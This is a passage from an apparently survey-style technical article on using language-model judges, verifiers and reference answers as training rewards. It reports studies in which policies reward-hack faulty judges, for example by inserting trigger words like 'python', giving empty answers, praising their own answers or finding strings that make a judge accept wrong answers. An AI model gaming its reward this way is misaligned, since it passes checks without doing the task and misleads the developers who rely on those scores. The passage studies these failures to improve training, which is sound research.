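Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge a contrary result from an earlier study by Agrawal and colleagues, which found that Prism-src did not rank systems higher than people did just because the systems' output resembled its own. Deutsch and colleagues reply that the bias exists even if it didn't distort those rankings.

The argument also covers a current language model that judges without a reference, since its score depends only on the question and the answer. But every scoring rule, even a perfect one, has an answer that it scores highest. This causes self-preference only if that answer resembles what the judge would write. It does for Prism-src, because the metric is the log-probability from a translation model. A prompted judge, however, can reject an answer it would have written itself, as Qwen2-72B did with many of its wrong sudoku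 answers in Song and colleagues' tests. The argument is therefore weakest where the generation-verification gap is large.

Deutsch and colleagues predicted that models would favour their own answers and those of similar models, and current judges often do when there is no easy way to check an answer. All eight of Ansari and colleagues' judges favoured their own medical answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges favoured models that behave like them, and Koyama and colleagues found that models in some families favoured each other. But nine of Yang and colleagues' 20 models preferred other models' answers, which shouldn't happen if every judge simply rewarded resemblance to itself.

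Deutsch and colleagues also warn that anyone can search for the answers a fixed metric scores highest, even if the metric doesn't resemble the system that produced them. Using the metric COMET-QE to choose among a translation system's candidates raised the score 38% above the best competition entry for German to English, but reference-based metrics often rated the chosen translations as average or worse. Training a policy against a frozen judge is a much more thorough search of the same kind.

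## What happens when a model is trained on the score?

A benchmark tests a judge on answers collected beforehand. Training changes which answers the judge has to score, because each update makes high-scoring answers more common. A scoring mistake that is rare on the benchmark can come up constantly after a few hundred training steps.

### Random errors and repeatable ones

Suppose a judge accepts right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, and a share p of the policy's answers is right. If the errors are random, nothing about an answer affects its chance of acceptance except whether it is right. Then

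average reward = f + (t − f)p

The average reward rises with p whenever t is greater than f, so the policy can raise it only by answering correctly more often. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, each extra percentage point of correct answers adds 0.8 points to the average reward, compared with 1 point under a perfect judge.

Now suppose the same judge accepts, with probability 0.95, any answer that says the problem has no solution, even though every problem has one. A policy that is always right earns 0.9 on average, while one that always gives this answer earns 0.95. The policy with the highest average score therefore always says there is no solution, which is always wrong.

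The flaw would barely change the judge's benchmark score. If half the test answers are right and 1% of the wrong ones are of this kind, the judge's accuracy is 89.6% instead of 90%.

Lowering the 0.95 to 0.85 would make perfect accuracy a better strategy than the trick, but few policies can achieve it. A policy that can get at most three answers in eight right scores 0.4 on average by trying to answer correctly, less than half of what it would score with the trick. The incentive to use the trick is therefore strongest on hard questions, where the policy also has the most to learn.

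### How much random error training can take

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) works out how GRPO responds to random errors. If q is the share of wrong answers, then

rate of change of q = −η · (J/σ) · q²(1 − q)², where J = t − f

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J determines how accuracy changes. Accuracy rises towards 100% if J is positive, drifts if J is zero, and falls towards zero if J is negative. For the judge that solves the bat-and-ball puzzle just as the policy does, J is 0.375 − 0.625 = −0.25, so training on its verdicts would gradually make the policy stop giving the right answer.

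Experiments mostly agree with the formula. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty verifiers. In one of them, *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025), Lv, Xie and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which lowers J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared to 75.9% with correct rewards. When they reversed the rewards on half the questions, it learned nothing, as the formula predicts. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30% reversed, where the formula predicts only slower learning.

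Slower learning can also mean a worse final model if the training budget is fixed. In *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (2026), El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues trained models for a set number of passes through the data, and random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. False positives did more harm than false negatives in coding experiments from *Rate or Fate?*, as reported by Gupta and Joshi. With J fixed at 0.3, the model scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 for correct rewards.

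One result doesn't fit the theory. In *Spurious Rewards* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained on random rewards, compared with 29.1 points when trained on rewards based on correct answers. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the model may have seen the test problems during earlier training. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, while Llama 3.1 8B could do so for 3.8%. This casts some doubt on the evidence for every training method whose best results come from that model and that test, including part of the evidence for majority voting.

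### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied repeatable errors by adding faults to a verifier that was always right. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With the fault-free verifier, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

| Fault in the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
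|---|---|
| Random errors | Rises more slowly, usually to a similar level |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Rises after a longer delay |
| Accepts answers close to the right number | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Levels off at 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to 0.6% |

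False negatives did little lasting harm, even when the verifier at first rejected nearly every correct answer. When the verifier rejected answers in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive words that confused the language detector.

The two trigger words had different effects because they came with different habits. A model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then mostly reasoned as before. A model rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like a program, made up its output and gave that as the answer. Egashira and colleagues measure the effect of these habits with a trigger's "conditional advantage", the average advantage that a correct verifier would give to answers containing the trigger. Common triggers led to collapse when this value was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative value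 tended to die out, because the true part of the reward discouraged them before the model could exploit them.

Training plateaus because the verifier ends up accepting almost every answer. When it accepted answers close to the right number, its false-positive rate approached 100% by about step 50, so GRPO had almost no differences in reward to learn from.

A verifier's initial error rate poorly predicted how much it would harm the trained model. The team halved the range of wrong numbers that the verifier accepted by keeping only those on one side of the right answer. This verifier made fewer mistakes at the start but produced worse models, probably because they learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

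These faults are artificial, but real judges have similar ones. Even judges given a reference answer have accepted nearly empty answers, and policies trained against such judges have learned to produce them. A reference answer reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the judge is still a language model reading text that the policy wrote.

Gupta and Joshi describe *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained policies on medical questions. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge, but when other judges compared the trained and untrained models' answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% of prompts. The strong judge had applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric left out too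 much.

Benchmark accuracy still helps predict whether training with a judge will improve a policy. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, judges with at most 81% accuracy on VerifyBench made the policy worse, and those with at least 92% improved it. Smaller differences in accuracy are less informative. One study in the survey found that training with a checklist judge produced better policies than training with specialised reward models that had beaten it on RewardBench.

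### A model that chooses its own reward

In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (October 2026), Zhong trained Qwen3.5-2B on rewards it gave its own answers. The model answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself, including its feelings, the risks of AI, and moral dilemmas. After each answer, a follow-up question asked what reward it would give from 0 to 9, without mentioning any criteria. That number was the reward for 600 steps of GRPO training, with 16 answers to each prompt.

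Rating replies earned a reward only for naming a valid number, so training never directly rewarded generous ratings. But the same weights produced both the answers and the ratings, so the rating standard could shift as the model changed. The standard was already lenient before training. In a test at that stage, the model named a single number in 71 of 248 replies, and 42 of those numbers were 9.

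Zhong ran the experiment 60 times, 30 with a neutral request for a grade and 30 with a question that mentioned the model could use the chance to shape itself. All the runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but they produced different personas. Some claimed human-like feelings or professed love for the universe. One type of persona was a Party loyalist, another wrote strings of hyphenated words, and one persona called itself the Guardian Angel of China. In some runs, the model learned to include praise for its answer in the answer itself, as in "Here is a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10."

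A likely explanation is that chance differences in the early samples grew because whatever the model happened to rate highly became more common, with no outside standard to correct this. The self-praise is the clearest sign of reward hacking, since it raises the rating without improving anything. The other changes are harder to call errors because most of these prompts have no right answer.

Zhong calls this mostly a toy project and didn't test most of the design choices separately. Many trained models also answered yes to almost any question, so their claims to be conscious or to suffer are hard to interpret. The experiment used one small model with no criteria, so it doesn't show how a larger judge with a good rubric would behave.

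### Freezing the judge or updating it

Freezing the judge would have stopped its standard from drifting in that experiment. But a frozen judge's errors also stay the same, so a policy can learn to exploit them, as Simonds and colleagues' policy did under three of four prompts.

A frozen judge may also miss more errors as the policy improves. According to Gupta and Joshi, *Variation in Verification* (2026) tested a judge without references on answers from increasingly strong models, and the share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17%. A judge that accepts 83% of wrong answers gives a useful signal only if it accepts more than 83% of right ones. The study compared different models instead of following one through training, but an improving policy would presumably cause the same problem.

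Updating the judge along with the policy lets it adapt as the policy changes, but doesn't guarantee that its judgments improve. The best direct comparison comes from the Intuitor experiments, which used self-certainty, a confidence score, as the reward. When a frozen copy of the model computed the score, the policy began exploiting it at around step 100. When the current model computed it, no exploitation appeared in the full 150 steps. Longer runs by other teams collapsed even with the updated score, so updating may only delay the problem.

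A third option is to repair the judge when someone finds a flaw. In *AdvJudge-Zero* (2026), as Gupta and Joshi summarise it, Li, Wu and Liu trained a policy against a yes-or-no judge on maths problems. In five of ten runs the policy collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers. The team searched for short strings that made the judge output yes and trained it to reject them. False positives during training fell from an average of 655 to 42, and none of the collapses recurred. A new search still found strings that made the repaired judges accept wrong answers 9% to 31% of the time. The repair greatly helped against the policy they tested, but someone would have to keep searching for new strings.

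### Hiding the reasoning

If the judge sees only the final answer, the policy can't influence its score with a confident explanation. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, "python" could not have affected a verifier that read only the number in the answer box. That verifier could still have accepted numbers that were close to correct but wrong, because that fault concerns the answer itself.

There is little direct evidence on how much hiding the reasoning from the judge helps in training. In Simonds and colleagues' study, the judge already saw only the part of the output marked as the answer, and the policy put its misleading calculations in that part. Hiding the reasoning works best if a program extracts the answer and rejects anything else in the marked part. But it also prevents the judge from objecting to a right answer reached by bad reasoning, such as splitting 10 cents "to be fair",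 and it would leave nothing to judge in a proof or an essay.

### Models that reward each other

The judge and the policy can also be different models that train together. In *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026), two models judge each other by majority vote instead of by written verdicts. Each model writes 12 answers to a maths question, and an answer earns 1 if it matches the other model's most frequent answer.

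Their analysis takes one question at a time and lumps all wrong answers together. If a and b are the two models' chances of answering correctly, the first model changes at the rate

g(a) · (2V(b) − 1)

where V(b) is the probability that the second model's vote is right and g(a) is always positive. The direction therefore depends only on the partner. A model trained on its own vote ends up right if it starts above 50%. Two models that learn at the same speed both end up right if a + b is greater than 1, and both wrong if it is less.

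| Starting chances | Each trained on its own vote | Trained on each other's votes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 20% | First right, second wrong | Both right |
| 60% and 30% | First right, second wrong | Both wrong |
| 37.5% and 37.5% | Both wrong | Both wrong |

Yang and colleagues stress cases like the first row, where a strong model corrects a weak one. The theorem also allows cases like the second row, where a model that would have succeeded alone fails because of its partner. The method should therefore help most when the models that get a question right are confident and those that get it wrong are unsure. Pairing two models won't help with the bat-and-ball puzzle if both usually answer 10 cents.

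In the experiments, the benefits outweighed the losses. The team paired a Qwen model with a Llama model of similar size and gave one of them rephrased questions. These are the average scores on seven tests of maths, code and science:

| Model | Before training | Own majority vote | Partner's vote | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1% | 47.3% | 49.3% | 47.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.7% | 43.1% | 43.9% | 43.0% |
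| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.7% | 46.1% | 47.7% | 47.1% |

The small lead over training on true answers is weak evidence of a real advantage. For Qwen2.5-7B, it comes entirely from GPQA, where the version with rephrased questions scored 31.3%, training on true answers gave 24.2%, and guessing gives 25%. The training was on maths, and on all three maths tests that model did better with true answers. The rephrased questions also came from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, so the version that used them had some outside help.

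The comparison with self-voting is more convincing. Late in training, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models were about 22 points more accurate on MATH-500 when trained on a partner's votes than on their own, because the self-voting runs had collapsed. Training two models takes twice the computing power, so for a fairer comparison the team also trained both models on their own votes and pooled each pair's answers. The pairs that had trained together still scored 2.0 to 3.1 points higher.

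The differences between partners seem to matter, since runs with less agreement gained more over self-voting. By the end of training, two models of the same family gave the same majority answer 79.8% of the time, compared with 68.4% for models of different families, and rephrasing the questions lowered this to 60.4%. Even a weaker partner helped. Qwen2.5-7B reached 55.8% when the 3-billion-parameter version only supplied votes and 57.4% when the smaller model was trained too, which is some evidence for updating the scorer along with the policy.

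Adding more models may provide less new information than their number suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made such similar mistakes that their votes provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Like other voting methods, *Co-RL* can't score essays.

### Stopping when a labelled sample gets worse

None of these methods tells developers when the reward has stopped tracking quality. The reward formula can be turned round to estimate accuracy:

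p = (average reward − f) / (t − f)

If a team measured t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 before training and later sees an average reward of 0.9, the formula gives an accuracy of 100%. But if the policy has learned to exploit the judge and f has risen to 0.9, the average reward is 0.9 whatever the accuracy. The team needs correct labels for some of the current policy's answers to tell these cases apart.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines a few human labels with many verdicts from a judge. The method estimates the model's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, and uses the labelled answers to rule out implausible error rates. The basic version lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar alternatives, and a version that grouped answers by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30%. The paper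 covers the evaluation of finished models. During training, human labels would go out of date as the policy changed, though a rule that matches answers to references could re-mark the model's answers to a fixed set of questions at every checkpoint.

A small sample of labelled answers is enough if the aim is only to catch a collapse in accuracy. With 100 answers and an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so detecting a decline of a few points takes many more answers. The checks also have to continue throughout training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that planted eight biases in rubric judges. Policies began exploiting six of them, the first after 68 steps and the last after 478.

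A stronger model is a risky substitute for correct labels. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), which the survey also covers, policies trained on scores from reasoning judges learned to write answers that fooled the stronger judge used to check them. These policies won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark, so a team tracking that score would have seen no reason to stop training.

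Stopping early keeps the progress made so far, but using correct labels in training can allow more. Egashira and colleagues switched to the true verifier for one step in every ten. Where training had levelled off too low, it now approached the normal result, but took longer. The models kept the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer, so only the true verifier still affected training. In the case where training had collapsed, using the true verifier for one step in ten only slowed the decline, and preventing it required using the true verifier on every second step.

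## How far can the reference itself be trusted?

Egashira and colleagues could use a true verifier because they built the arithmetic task themselves and knew every answer. Most developers depend on references that other people or models wrote, and on a program or a judge to compare answers with them. Both the references and the comparisons can be wrong.

### Wrong answer keys

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found errors in about 5% of the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K. On most of the benchmarks it examined, more than half of the models' apparent failures were due to bad labels. Gupta and Joshi list higher error rates for two other datasets: 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, which grades the steps of maths solutions.

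The highest error rate comes from BIRD, where the reference is a database query that answers a plain-English question. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 600 BIRD training examples by hand and had to correct 372 of them, or 62%. Models trained on the original examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

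Checking answer keys by hand is slow, so some teams use a model. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) found incorrect keys in its training data, then used GPT-OSS-120B to solve the problems and a second model to compare its answers with the keys. The first attempt confirmed about 80% of the keys, and four more attempts at the rest confirmed another 8%. The remaining 12% include wrong keys and problems that were too hard for the solver. Keeping only confirmed keys therefore discards some of the references that could have taught the model the most.

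A wrong key does more harm in training when the policy makes the same mistake. If the key to the bat-and-ball puzzle gave 10 cents, the five wrong answers would earn the reward, just as they do under a majority vote. If it gave 7 cents, no answer would match and the model would learn nothing from the question.

Zhu and Kang used wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the references for 12,769 maths problems, then trained the same model on them. It scored 9% lower on MATH-500 than with correct references, and about the same as when it was rewarded for putting any answer in a box. *Spurious Rewards* had reported a smaller loss with wrong references from the same source, but 16.4% of those references were actually right. When only 10% of the references were wrong, the loss was 1.5%, so an error rate like GSM8K's probably does limited damage.

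Using random whole numbers as references did more harm, leaving the model 6.7% to 27.8% below its starting level. This is surprising, because an answer should hardly ever match a random number. The rare accidental matches may have caused the drop, since a single match in a group of 16 gets an advantage of about +3.9.

Some questions have no usable reference answer. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, reviewed the 4,428 problems of Omni-MATH, a collection from mathematics olympiads. They marked 247 as impossible to solve from the text or to check against an exact answer. For 28 problems with a missing picture, GPT-5 replied that it lacked the information it needed. GPT-5 mini, judging with the reference in view, marked all 28 replies wrong, and a model trained on such verdicts would learn to guess instead of saying that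 information is missing.

A reference answer can also be correct when written but wrong a year later, as with a question about who holds an office. This hardly affects mathematics, but it matters a great deal for news and sport.

### Right answers that a rule rejects

Even when the reference answer is correct, a matching rule may fail to recognise a right answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers on answers to problems from four maths training sets. It judged the checkers against GPT-4o's verdicts, which agreed closely with human verdicts on a sample of 1,000. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but they also rejected many right answers.

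| Questions | Right answers rejected by a rule |
|---|---|
| MATH-500, in a study cited by Gupta and Joshi | 10.4% |
| Four maths training sets, average (Huang and colleagues) | 14% |
| Skywork-OR1, one of the four (Huang and colleagues) | 22% |
| General science (Huang and colleagues) | over 40% |

The checkers rejected more right answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers are more complicated to write down.

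In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 38.5% of the 226,000 maths answers a rule had rejected were right. This is a share of the rejected answers, while the table gives shares of the right ones. The model had written about a million answers, so the rule probably rejected roughly a tenth of the right ones, in line with the other maths results. The most common cause of these wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by differences in formatting and notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

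These rejections do the most harm on hard questions, where the policy produces few right answers. Early in one of Xu and colleagues' training runs, the rule marked all of the policy's answers wrong on 50% of the questions, while model judges did so on 35%. The policy therefore got no signal from the 15% of questions where the two differed, although it had solved each of them at least once.

Many of the failures are easy to fix. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote correct answers without changing their meaning and ran them through four checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. For one common configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, so a full stop after a correct answer could get it rejected. Models don't produce such rewrites at the same rates, so these figures don't show how often the checkers make errors in a typical training run.

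Xin also found a checker that accepted wrong answers because it allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000. If the key was 10,000, it accepted 10,001. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the key was below 10,000 and accepted every one it could process when the key was above that. A policy would rarely benefit from this in school maths, but off-by-one errors are typical in counting problems with large answers.

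A model judge handles unusual wording better than a rule does, but it accepts more wrong answers. On MATH-500, the rule in the table accepted no wrong answers, while a model judge accepted 33.6% of them and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found little difference between training with a rule and training with a judge when the answers were numbers or simple expressions, but a large difference when they were more complex mathematical objects. *Cooper* (2025) applied a rule and a small judge to a mixed collection of 65,000 maths answers and kept the 58,700 on which they agreed, so they disagreed on about a tenth.

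Huang and colleagues combined the rule with a small judge, which checked only the answers that the rule rejected. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on six maths tests from 55.0% to 57.3%, and a longer run with the rule alone didn't close the gap. But when they fine-tuned the judge to be more accurate, the policy learned to exploit it.

Some equivalent answers are hard to recognise, even for a judge trained for the task. One Omni-MATH problem has the reference Σ min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1), summed over i from 1 to n. GPT-5 answered ⌈n(n + 1)/3⌉, which is equal to the reference for every n. Omni-Judge, a model trained to grade this benchmark, rejected the answer because the two formulas had different forms, while GPT-5 mini correctly judged them equal. Two mathematicians reviewed 100 of the cases in which these judges disagreed about GPT-5's answers. Excluding faulty problems, Omni-Judge was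 wrong in 96.4% of the reviewed cases.

### One reference, several good answers

A reference can be correct and still leave out other correct answers. In the maths data that Zhu and Kang cleaned, GPT-5 Pro found such references in 9.0% of the problems. The true rate for maths is probably lower, because Zhu and Kang looked only at problems where a program had marked a model's answer wrong.

Another Omni-MATH problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference lists four pairs but omits (9, 2), which works because 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave a general condition that covers every valid pair. GPT-5 mini marked GPT-5's answer wrong because it had been instructed to treat the reference as correct.

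Estimation problems have the same weakness. Omni-MATH has 54 of them, and the contests they come from gave partial credit for close answers. One of GPT-5's estimates would have earned 18.44 points out of 20, but the judge marked it wrong because it didn't match the exact number in the key.

The difficulty with longer answers is deciding how much of the reference they have to cover. Zhang (2026) tested this in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, using answers that covered only half of the reference, though everything in them could be true. Judges that broke the reference into claims and checked for each one in the answer detected the omission 75% to 95% of the time. Judges that broke the answer into claims and checked for each one in the reference detected it only 13% to 56% of the time, because an answer can pass that check while leaving out half the material.

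If a good answer must be complete, checking it for every claim in the reference seems the better method. But on 60 examples that Zhang labelled by hand to a looser standard, checking the answer's own claims did slightly better than an overall judgement against a rubric, the reverse of the earlier result. No comparable error rate exists for open requests, where a good answer may share little with the reference, because measuring one would require agreement on which omissions matter.

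### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined solutions by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained only on whether its final answers were right. Some solutions reached the right answer despite flaws, which annotators sorted into six types.

| Flaw | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ignores a condition, such as dividing by x without checking that it isn't zero | 34 |
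| Invalid method that happens to give the right number, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalises from a few cases | 21 |
| "Miracle step": the right result appears without any derivation | 21 |
| Assumes something unproved that happens to be true | 18 |
| Makes an error that doesn't affect the answer | 15 |

Some of these flaws would lose a student only a mark or two. Miracle steps are more serious, and Mang and colleagues suspect the model had memorised the answers. They had it answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The right one was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws.

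Larger models also reach right answers through bad reasoning, though it's hard to say how often. The team tested four of them on 32 problems, chosen because the small model had used bad reasoning every time it got them right. Among the problems each larger model got right, the reasoning was unsound in 4 of 29 for GPT-5, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. The rates should be lower on ordinary problems.

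*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) defends the opposite view, that rewarding correct answers also encourages correct reasoning. The two positions are compatible. Sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, so rewarding answers favours it on average. But on a problem the policy can only get right through a shortcut, the shortcut receives all the reward.

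As a remedy, Mang and colleagues scored the whole solution against a rubric written for the problem. On AIME 2024, the share of problems the model solved with sound reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, and miracle steps became 71% less common.

### Judges that overrule the reference

The judge's mistakes so far have mostly come from misreading an answer or following a bad reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) show in *Judging Against the Reference* that a judge may also disregard the reference. They took questions from four factual datasets and paired each true reference with a false one. GPT-4o then wrote one answer that agreed with the true reference and one that agreed with the false reference. Thirteen models graded both answers against each reference. Their task was to judge by the given reference, so they should have accepted whichever answer matched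 it.

The team made the false references in two main ways. A random swap replaced the correct answer with another answer of the same type from the same dataset. For example, Bing Russell replaced Shere Khan as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. A plausible swap used a believable falsehood written by GPT-5, such as that Iceland is made up of glaciers, when the original answer was volcanoes. The team kept only false references that all thirteen judges had rejected when asked about them directly.

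These are some results for random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions. The last two columns show what the judges accepted when the reference was false.

| Judge | Accuracy, true reference | Accuracy, false reference | Accepted the answer matching the false reference | Accepted the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 76.9% |
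| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 18.3% | 8.8% |
| Qwen-3-4B with reasoning | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 16.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 8.2% |

Models with similar accuracy can behave differently. GPT-4o rejected nearly all answers. It rejected true answers because they didn't match the reference, and answers that did match apparently because they were false. The small reasoning model mostly accepted both kinds.

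Random swaps are an extreme test, since real answer keys rarely contain errors as obvious as naming an actor as Mowgli's enemy. With plausible swaps, which look more like real errors, accuracy on SciQ fell by 22.0 points for GPT-4o, 3.5 for Qwen-3-30B with reasoning, and 1.3 for GPT-5.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the judges relied more on their own knowledge than on the reference. Swapping in a famous person lowered accuracy more than swapping in an obscure one, and the judges departed from the reference more often on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly, which they would know less well. When GPT-4o had to reason step by step, its drop in accuracy on the SciQ random swaps grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points. The team read 50 cases where this reasoning had turned a correct verdict wrong, and in all 50 GPT-4o had explicitly used its own knowledge to contradict the reference.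 Instructing it to use only the reference reduced the drop to 34.1 points.

Lee and colleagues also claim that greater capacity doesn't solve the problem. This is true of the models without reasoning, since Qwen-3-30B did slightly worse than Qwen-3-4B. But their results show much smaller drops for the strongest reasoning models, with Qwen-3-30B losing 13.8 points with reasoning and GPT-5 losing 2.3. Size also seems to matter once a model has reasoning training, since Qwen-3-4B with reasoning still lost 40.0 points. GPT-4o did worse when asked to reason, so the benefit probably comes from the training and not from the extra text. The failure looks more like a weakness of particular models than the fundamental limitation they describe.

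### Who is right when they disagree

A judge given a reference therefore still relies partly on what it learned in training, and how much varies by model. This can be useful when the reference is false. Qwen-2.5-72B accepted the true answer far more often than the false answer that matched the reference, so training on its verdicts would favour the true answer. GPT-4o accepted both about equally often, so its verdicts would provide almost no training signal. GPT-5 followed the reference most closely, which makes it the best judge in the table when references are correct but the most harmful when they are false, because it would train the policy to give the false answer.

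The same independence is a problem when the judge is wrong and the reference could have corrected it. Lee and colleagues' results are fairly encouraging. In one test, they used only questions where the judge's answer differed from the true reference, and they used the judge's answer as the false reference. Accuracy was nearly the same with either reference, which suggests that judges can follow a correction when they don't hold the mistaken belief strongly. Krumdick and colleagues' judges also recovered most of their lost agreement when given a human-written reference. The greater danger is a confident mistake, such as a popular misconception, and swapping true references for false ones doesn't test that directly.

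How much a judge should defer to the reference answers depends on how accurate each is. Suppose 95% of the references are correct and the judge would answer 70% of the questions correctly, with independent errors. The reference is right and the judge wrong on 28.5% of questions, while the judge is right and the reference wrong on 3.5%. Leaving aside questions where both are wrong, the reference is right in 89% of disagreements, so the judge should defer. If the judge would instead answer 98% correctly, the two figures become 1.9% and 4.9%, and the reference is right in only 28% of disagreements. Once a judge is more accurate than the references, a disagreement is a reason for developers to check the reference before they train on it.

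## How much reference data does feedback at scale need?

Developers need to obtain a reference only once per question, and can then reuse it to score new answers on every pass through the data with almost no extra work. With a self-judge, nobody has to solve new questions, but the judge has to run again for every answer the policy writes.

| Feedback | Cost of a new question | Cost of each answer | Where it fails |
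|---|---|---|---|
| Reference and matching rule | Someone has to solve it | Almost nothing | Unsolved questions, and answers a rule can't compare |
| Reference and judge | Someone has to write a good answer | One or more judge calls | Unsolved questions |
| Self-judge | Nothing | One or more judge calls | Questions where the judge repeats the policy's mistakes |
| Majority vote | Nothing | Almost nothing | Popular wrong answers, and essays |
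| External check | Tests or a formal statement | Running a program | Tasks no program can check |

Papers often call expert answers prohibitively expensive but seldom give a price. A model's answers are much cheaper. Shi and colleagues paid about $40 for 60,000 references, less than a tenth of a cent each. The time experts need is easier to estimate than their price. In *TASTE*, researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal they scored. At that pace, writing references for 45,000 questions would take 7,500 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work. Hard questions take longer, and one expert may not be enough. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) cites evidence that people with or studying for a PhD can get up to 40% of problems wrong in subjects such as physics.

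Self-judging can also take a lot of computation. Motwani and colleagues' method, for example, uses hundreds of comparisons per question. More computation reduces random errors in the verdicts, but it doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

### Correcting a judge with a few true labels

One compromise is to let a judge score everything and use a small number of true labels to correct its average. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows a limit to this approach when the aim is to measure a model's accuracy. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method of correction can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half.

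The standard correction is called prediction-powered inference. The judge scores a large set of answers, and people label a small set that the judge has also scored. Then

corrected accuracy = judge's average on the large set + average of (true label − judge's verdict) on the small set

Suppose the judge passes 85% of 10,000 unlabelled answers. On 200 labelled answers, it passes 84%, but only 78% of the 200 are correct. Subtracting this 6-point overestimate from 85% gives a corrected accuracy of 79% for the large set. A refined version of this correction blends the 79% with the plain average of the 200 labels, and gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are uninformative.

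However many verdicts the judge produces, the correction still depends on the small set. With an unlimited supply of verdicts, the method does the work of this many times more labels:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. 100 labels are worth 133 when the correlation is 0.5, and 526 when it is 0.9. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method does better with yes-or-no verdicts, unless it also models how the judge behaves on particular questions.

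The remaining step is to show that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge is right no more often than the model. The proof assumes that both are right at least 50% of the time, then checks every combination of error rates that could give the maximum. To see why the limit is one half, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge's verdicts are also 90% accurate. In the best case, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers and its 10 mistakes are rejections of right ones, so half of its rejections are false alarms. This gives a ρ² of 0.44, which means each label used with the judge provides as much information as 1.8 labels without it. As both accuracies approach 100%, this multiple approaches 2.

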